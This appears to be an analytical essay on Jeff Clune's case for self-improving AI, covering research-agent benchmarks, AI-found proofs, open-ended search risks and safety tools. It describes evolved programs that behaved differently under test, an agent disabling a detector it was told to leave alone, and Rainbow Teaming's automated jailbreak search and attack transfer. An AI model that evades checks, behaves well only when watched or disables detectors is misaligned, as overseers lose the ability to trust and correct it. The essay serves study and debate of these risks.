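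Prime Intellect's 153 speedrun trials lie between a benchmark and open research. The goal was fixed, as in Recursive's speedrun, but the score was the number of training steps instead of the time. The agents received eight powerful graphics chips and a working program that needed 3,290 steps, but they had no internet access. They had to find every improvement themselves, and some worked for more than a week. The best human result was 2,600 steps.

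| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

These are each model's best results. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one, so a typical run would do worse.

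The models mostly proposed the same ideas but differed in how they handled experiments. Weaker models gave up on an idea after a single test, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results and retried failed ideas when the surrounding program had changed. Claude Fable 5 eventually began testing pairs of changes that made results worse individually but improved them together. After one day it had reached only 3,010 steps, so about half of its total gain came later.

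That kind of persistence is a large part of being a good researcher, and it resembles the way Clune's archives keep a poor variant in case it leads to a better one. But none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. All the ingredients that worked resembled ones already in the literature, and even the best model fell short of what people had achieved.

### What other researchers expect

Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Most expected AI to move gradually from a tool to developing AI on its own, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about when this automation would happen, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

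Company researchers see stronger models earlier, which is a reason to take them seriously, but they also work in places where belief in rapid progress is common and often profitable. We can't tell from twenty-five interviews which effect is larger. The interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured, so some of these researchers may have changed their minds.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on training open language models, expects friction to grow as AI takes over more of the work, because more agents will duplicate more effort and compete for the same chips to test their ideas. Cotra's calculation gives this some support, since it implies that most of the extra labour is already wasted this way. The best reply is that the friction hasn't yet stopped the acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious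 bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Lambert's objection is stronger against an intelligence explosion than against Clune's forecast about research. Machines could do nearly all AI research while progress stayed at two or three times its old pace, because chips would still limit how many experiments the machines could run.

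Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the White House on AI, emphasises practical limits and tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a job and never write down. An experienced researcher may sense that a training run is going wrong before any chart shows it. A model that learned from published text would miss much of this knowledge.

But models can also learn by doing. In Prime Intellect's trials, the instructions gave a slightly wrong estimate of how much results vary by chance, and in 62 of roughly 100 runs the model measured the variation itself instead of trusting the estimate. In many runs it also found a second, smaller source of random variation that nobody had mentioned, and in some it used this finding to make its comparisons more precise. AI research suits this kind of learning unusually well because the model can do the whole job on a computer. Ball's point is stronger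 when the knowledge is a manual skill, such as a technician's ability to keep a difficult cell culture alive.

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster object to the goal itself. In a 2025 paper on what they call "co-improvement", they argue that researchers should build AI to work with people on AI research instead of replacing them, and that this would be faster and safer. Foerster himself helped build an automated researcher as a co-author of the AI Scientist paper.

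The evidence from Anthropic supports the case for human-AI collaboration more than it may seem to. The doubling that METR estimated came from people working with AI, and none of the work in Anthropic's survey was fully autonomous. The evidence therefore shows how productive collaboration can be, but much less about what would happen without people. The best reply is that collaboration may only be a stage. If agents produce ten times as much work, the time people need to read and direct it becomes the limit, and a company in a race has a strong reason to remove people from the process. That reply is persuasive about speed, but it doesn't address the argument about safety.

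### Mathematics moves first

Clune's second claim, that automation will spread from AI research to the other sciences, already has strong support in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. A computer has checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies seeing that work, and how much of the central idea came from the agents is in dispute.

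A month later, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly better approximations than the standard ones are out of practical reach. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The speedrun agents, by contrast, had only recombined known methods. An AI system can evidently produce a new idea when it has a precise problem and a reliable way to check the answer.

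People had posed both problems long before, so the proofs don't show that AI can choose good questions. The proofs support the claim that AI can do science, but they don't quite fit Clune's order of events. They came while people were still directing AI research, which is a reason to doubt that automating AI research has to come first.

Mathematics has an advantage over most sciences because a proof checker can accept or reject an argument without a physical experiment, so thousands of agents can try ideas and quickly find out which ones fail. In a biology laboratory, researchers have to wait for cells to grow, equipment breaks, and a failed experiment may mean that the idea was wrong or that somebody contaminated the sample. Clinical research is slower still because researchers have to recruit patients and wait for outcomes, which takes at least five years in a trial that measures five-year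 survival.

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with two spent on ideas, design and analysis and eight on experiments and trials. If AI reduced the two years to nothing, the project would still take eight, so it would go only 1.25 times as fast. Running more trials side by side would produce more drugs, but it would not shorten a trial that has to follow each patient for five years.

AI could save more time by choosing better drug candidates, since many of the years spent developing medicines go into drugs that turn out not to work. Good enough simulations could also replace some experiments, but researchers would first have to test them against real cells and patients, which is also slow.

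## His case for building self-improving AI despite the risks

Clune described the dangers of this research in the same 2019 essay in which he recommended it. He wrote that building an AI-generating algorithm means trying to start a runaway process that leads to an intelligence superior to our own. The change could be abrupt, so a scientist might start an experiment, go to sleep, and wake to find that it had worked.

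He also expected people to have less control over the values of an AI made this way. A researcher who copies the conditions of natural selection, with agents fighting to survive, may get violent or deceitful agents because those traits helped them win. If such contests worked faster, some groups would have a reason to use them anyway. The resulting AI would probably be a large black box, and researchers might take years to understand it when they needed to do so at once. Clune raised another worry, though he feared that doing so might damage his career. Evolution caused a vast amount of animal suffering in producing human intelligence, and a simulated version might do the same if artificial agents can feel.

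### A process that surprises its makers

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), which Clune wrote with Joel Lehman and many other researchers, collects cases in which evolving programs got around what their makers intended. In one, Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, while copying faster than ever in the main population.

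The programs understood nothing about the test. It deleted the fast programs it could detect, which left the ones it couldn't.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain why unwanted behavior is especially hard to prevent in an open-ended search. In ordinary machine learning, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the designer may want a helpful general AI but reward survival, hoping that intelligence will follow. The resulting agents have their own drives, which may match neither the reward nor the designer's wishes. For example, evolution selected for reproduction and produced people who feel hunger, which helped them survive when food was scarce but now contributes to obesity. The designer has about as much control over the agents as someone who writes the rules of an economy has over which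 companies appear.

They add that some of this drift may be welcome. Much of what people value, such as justice and art, came from their ability to question what evolution had shaped them to want, so a designer might hope that artificial agents would outgrow their incentives too. But people also outgrew evolution's incentives by using contraception, and a designer who had made humans to produce as many descendants as possible would consider that a serious loss of control. An AI that outgrew its incentives might be kinder than its makers or indifferent to them, and nobody knows how to ensure the kinder result.

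The evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so people can sometimes reshape what an open-ended process has made. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and left the pest unaffected. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed measuring predictability by running a search for a while, making several copies of it, and letting each continue with different random numbers. If the copies produced very different results, inspecting one run would not show that the next would be safe. The researchers made few confident recommendations because little research existed.

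Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) later formalized the problem in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They define a system as open-ended if an observer who keeps learning gets better at predicting what it produces, but one who stops learning will always face later output that is harder to predict. A safety check made today may therefore not cover what the system produces next year.

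This definition implies that testing open-ended AI once before release is not enough, and that the testers have to keep learning as the system changes. It doesn't show that open-ended AI will do harm, because something can be unpredictable without being dangerous. A program that endlessly invented new melodies, for example, could meet the definition.

### What he has asked of others

Clune has supported strong rules for the industry he now works in. He and 24 co-authors wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in 2024. The paper warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and that human extinction was a possible result. It cited estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, and asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their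 AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. Developers would have to show, in a structured argument called a safety case, that their plans kept risks acceptably low, and outside auditors would have access from the start of development. Until such laws existed, major AI companies were to publish "if-then" commitments, which state what safety measures a company will take if its system shows a particular dangerous ability.

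Clune has made similar points on his own. On the TalkRL podcast in 2023, he said that everyone in the field should take something like a Hippocratic oath, and that society needed to think hard about whether to build this technology and how fast. On Machine Learning Street Talk in January 2025, he favoured regulating the most advanced models and having democracies work together on AI. According to his CV, he was also a scientific advisor in 2025–2026 to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is trying to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing its own goals, which is close to the opposite of Recursive's aim.

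### His reasons for going ahead

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* (May 2026), Clune writes that he has thought about the question for over a decade and has often lost sleep over it. He tells readers who worry about self-improving AI, "I am one of you."

He gives three reasons for working on it:

- The potential benefits of superintelligence are tremendous and outweigh the risks.
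- Humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so the best thing he can do is help make it safe.
- Open-ended algorithms and self-improvement can themselves make AI development safer.

### Weighing the benefits

Clune hopes that superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance without further damage to the planet, and give everyone an excellent, nearly free education. He also expects disruption and thinks society will have to rethink how it shares resources. Even part of this would be an enormous gain, and he is right that delay harms people, since some who die of leukaemia this year might have lived if a cure had come sooner.

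But he gives no probability of catastrophe in the essay, and without one it is hard to say that the benefits outweigh the risks. The closest he came in 2019 was to write that if an asteroid had a 1% chance of ending civilisation, people would be foolish not to start discussing how to stop it. He offered this as an analogy and didn't present 1% as an estimate of the risk from AI.

Whether delaying superintelligence would save lives depends on how much the delay would lower the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, and about 8 billion are alive. On the very generous assumption that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would lead to about 60 million deaths. If superintelligence might instead kill everyone, each percentage point of that risk would amount to about 80 million expected deaths. By this rough calculation, a year's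 delay would save lives on average if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

This counts only people alive today, and counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay. But a delay might not lower the risk at all, because researchers might waste the extra year, or careless companies might catch up while careful ones waited. So someone who shares all of Clune's hopes could still favour going more slowly, depending on what they think the extra time would achieve.

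Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, made the related point in his reply to the essay that Clune leaves open whether it would be better to get powerful AI sooner or later. Clune did take a side in 2019, when he wrote that the benefits of possibly getting general AI faster outweighed the risks of getting it through an AI-GA. But he based this mainly on a general belief that technology does more good than harm, and he conceded that AI could be the exception. The 2026 essay lists many more benefits but makes no argument about timing.

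### What inevitability leaves open

Clune's belief that self-improving AI is inevitable also goes back to 2019, when he wrote that he struggled to think of a powerful technology that humanity had not invented soon after it became able to. Human cloning may be a counterexample, though a weak one. Biologists cloned monkeys in 2018, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. But cloning a person would bring little profit or military power, while self-improving AI could bring both.

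Clune is already right in a loose sense. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next (Fortune, *What is recursive self-improvement?*, 2026). The dispute is about AI that designs its successors without human involvement, which no company has said it has achieved.

Even if self-improving AI is inevitable, it could arrive in 2028 or in 2045, and the difference matters a great deal if safety research needs the time. A company founded to build it is presumably trying to make it arrive sooner.

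This is a problem for Clune's argument. If Recursive is too small to affect when self-improving AI arrives, it may also be too small to affect how safe that AI is, since building a safe system at one company doesn't stop another from building an unsafe one. A company important enough to shape the technology could probably also speed it up.

Clune reasonably answers that the largest companies are already using AI to speed up their own research, so Recursive may add little to the overall pace, and that few people know as much as its founders about how open-ended systems go wrong. He argued in 2019 that researchers who build AI-GAs should ideally do safety research on them too. Work on the Darwin Gödel Machine supports him, because a small experiment showed that an agent told to leave a detector alone might disable it anyway, and it is better to learn that from a coding agent than from a superintelligence.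 But this supports building small systems and studying them closely much more than it supports building the most powerful system possible.

David Krueger, who signed the *Science* paper with Clune, reached a different conclusion and now argues for a pause. He founded a non-profit called Evitable and explained in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that the name means "not inevitable". If people can still decide whether to build this technology, predicting that they will is no reason to help them. The prediction can also help make itself true, because companies that believe it have a reason to join the race.

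The paper they both signed gives Krueger some support. Bengio and colleagues asked governments to prepare to halt AI development, which would be pointless if nobody could halt it. They also noted that developers train the most powerful systems on billion-dollar supercomputers, which are hard to hide, and they wanted governments to monitor how developers use them.

But a pause would become harder to enforce over time. According to the same paper, AI training algorithms were becoming about 2.5 times more efficient each year. After five years at that rate, a developer could train an equally capable system with about a hundredth of the computation, even without better chips. A pause that also covered research would slow these gains, but governments would have to watch many more people and much smaller computers. Clune may be right that a permanent ban would fail, but a pause of several years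 looks more feasible, and his argument is not a reason to reject one.

### Using open-ended search to find failures

Clune's remaining reason is the easiest to test, because the tools exist. He cites *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), a method that searches for requests that make a language model give harmful answers. It builds on MAP-Elites, a search method that Clune co-invented. Clune was not an author of the paper, but his Recursive co-founder Tim Rocktäschel was.

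The search fills a grid of 100 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack. A language model takes a prompt from one cell and rewrites it to fit another, for example by turning a role-play about planning a crime into a misspelled request about fraud. The model under test answers the new prompt. A judge, also a language model, compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced, and the prompt that drew the more harmful answer stays in the cell. Attacks that work in one cell become starting points for attacks in others, as in Clune's other archives.

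About 92% of the prompts in the finished grid worked against a small version of Meta's Llama 2. The researchers then trained the model to refuse 1,200 of these prompts and tested it on 300 others from the same method. The success rate fell to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts worked.

That is a real improvement, but the 0.3% would be misleading on its own, because the training had almost eliminated the kinds of attack that the first search found, and a new search found others. Samvelyan and colleagues expect that more rounds would make the model even safer.

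Automated Capability Discovery looks for surprising strengths and weaknesses of any kind in a model. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a version in which one model acts as a scientist and invents new types of task for another. The scientist model writes the code that sets and scores each task, and drops tasks too similar to earlier ones. With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 distinct tasks at roughly 10 cents each. Human raters considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. GPT-4o could solve a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but one task showed that it could fail to make three simple edits to a sentence.

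No human team could easily write so many varied tests for each new model. But the automated scoring was slightly too generous, and it agreed with people less often on tasks they rated very difficult, which matter most for a system that may exceed human ability. The researchers recommend using the method to supplement existing safety tests.

Both methods also tested models that stayed the same during the test. A self-improving system would need new tests after every important change, which automation makes practical. But if the system kept only the changes that passed, it would be selected the same way Ofria's programs were. Over many rounds, it could come to behave well under the tester's conditions and differently elsewhere. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of the improvement process, though they would need a steady supply of new ones.

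The tools can also help attackers. On average, prompts that Rainbow Teaming found for one model were about half as successful against other models, so someone could develop attacks on a freely available model and use them against a commercial one.

Clune's evidence supports using open-ended search to test AI. It gives much less support to building self-improving AI, since researchers made both of these tools before Recursive existed and neither tool improves itself. To use this evidence as a case for self-improving AI, Clune would have to argue that only self-improving testers could keep up with it. That may be true, but it would be a reason to build the testers first.

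### What Recursive has promised

In the essay, Clune says Recursive will prioritise safety and alignment, and will scale up that work "as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful. Recursive makes a similar promise on its home page, and lists automated red teaming (searching for ways to make a model misbehave) among its team's areas of expertise. Neither text gives a safety budget, names an outside tester, or describes a result that would make the company stop.

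This falls well short of what Clune and his co-authors asked of major AI companies in *Science*. A third of the $650 million Recursive raised would be about $217 million. The comparison is a little unfair because Recursive is young, had just over 25 staff when it launched, and has published results involving small models and chip software. The company has also described how it checks those results for reward hacking, but the checks show whether an improvement is real, not whether the improved system is safe to run or release.

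Recursive's home page says the company is "confident it is time to massively scale up" safe, open-ended, self-improving AI, which comes close to taking a position on the speed of development. Four months after the launch, several leaders of the AI industry joined a call to slow down. Fortune quotes Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, calling fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

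Clune wrote his essay before that call and doesn't discuss slowing down in it. He could support a slowdown without contradicting himself. A small company that stopped alone would probably change little, but a rule that bound every company would remove much of the pressure to race. He has also already endorsed the idea that governments should be able to halt dangerous development. If he did support a slowdown, he would need to say what kind of rule Recursive would accept.

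Recursive could publish an if-then commitment without waiting for a law or for its competitors. Now would be a good time because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, it is easier to show that a system is safe while its abilities are limited.
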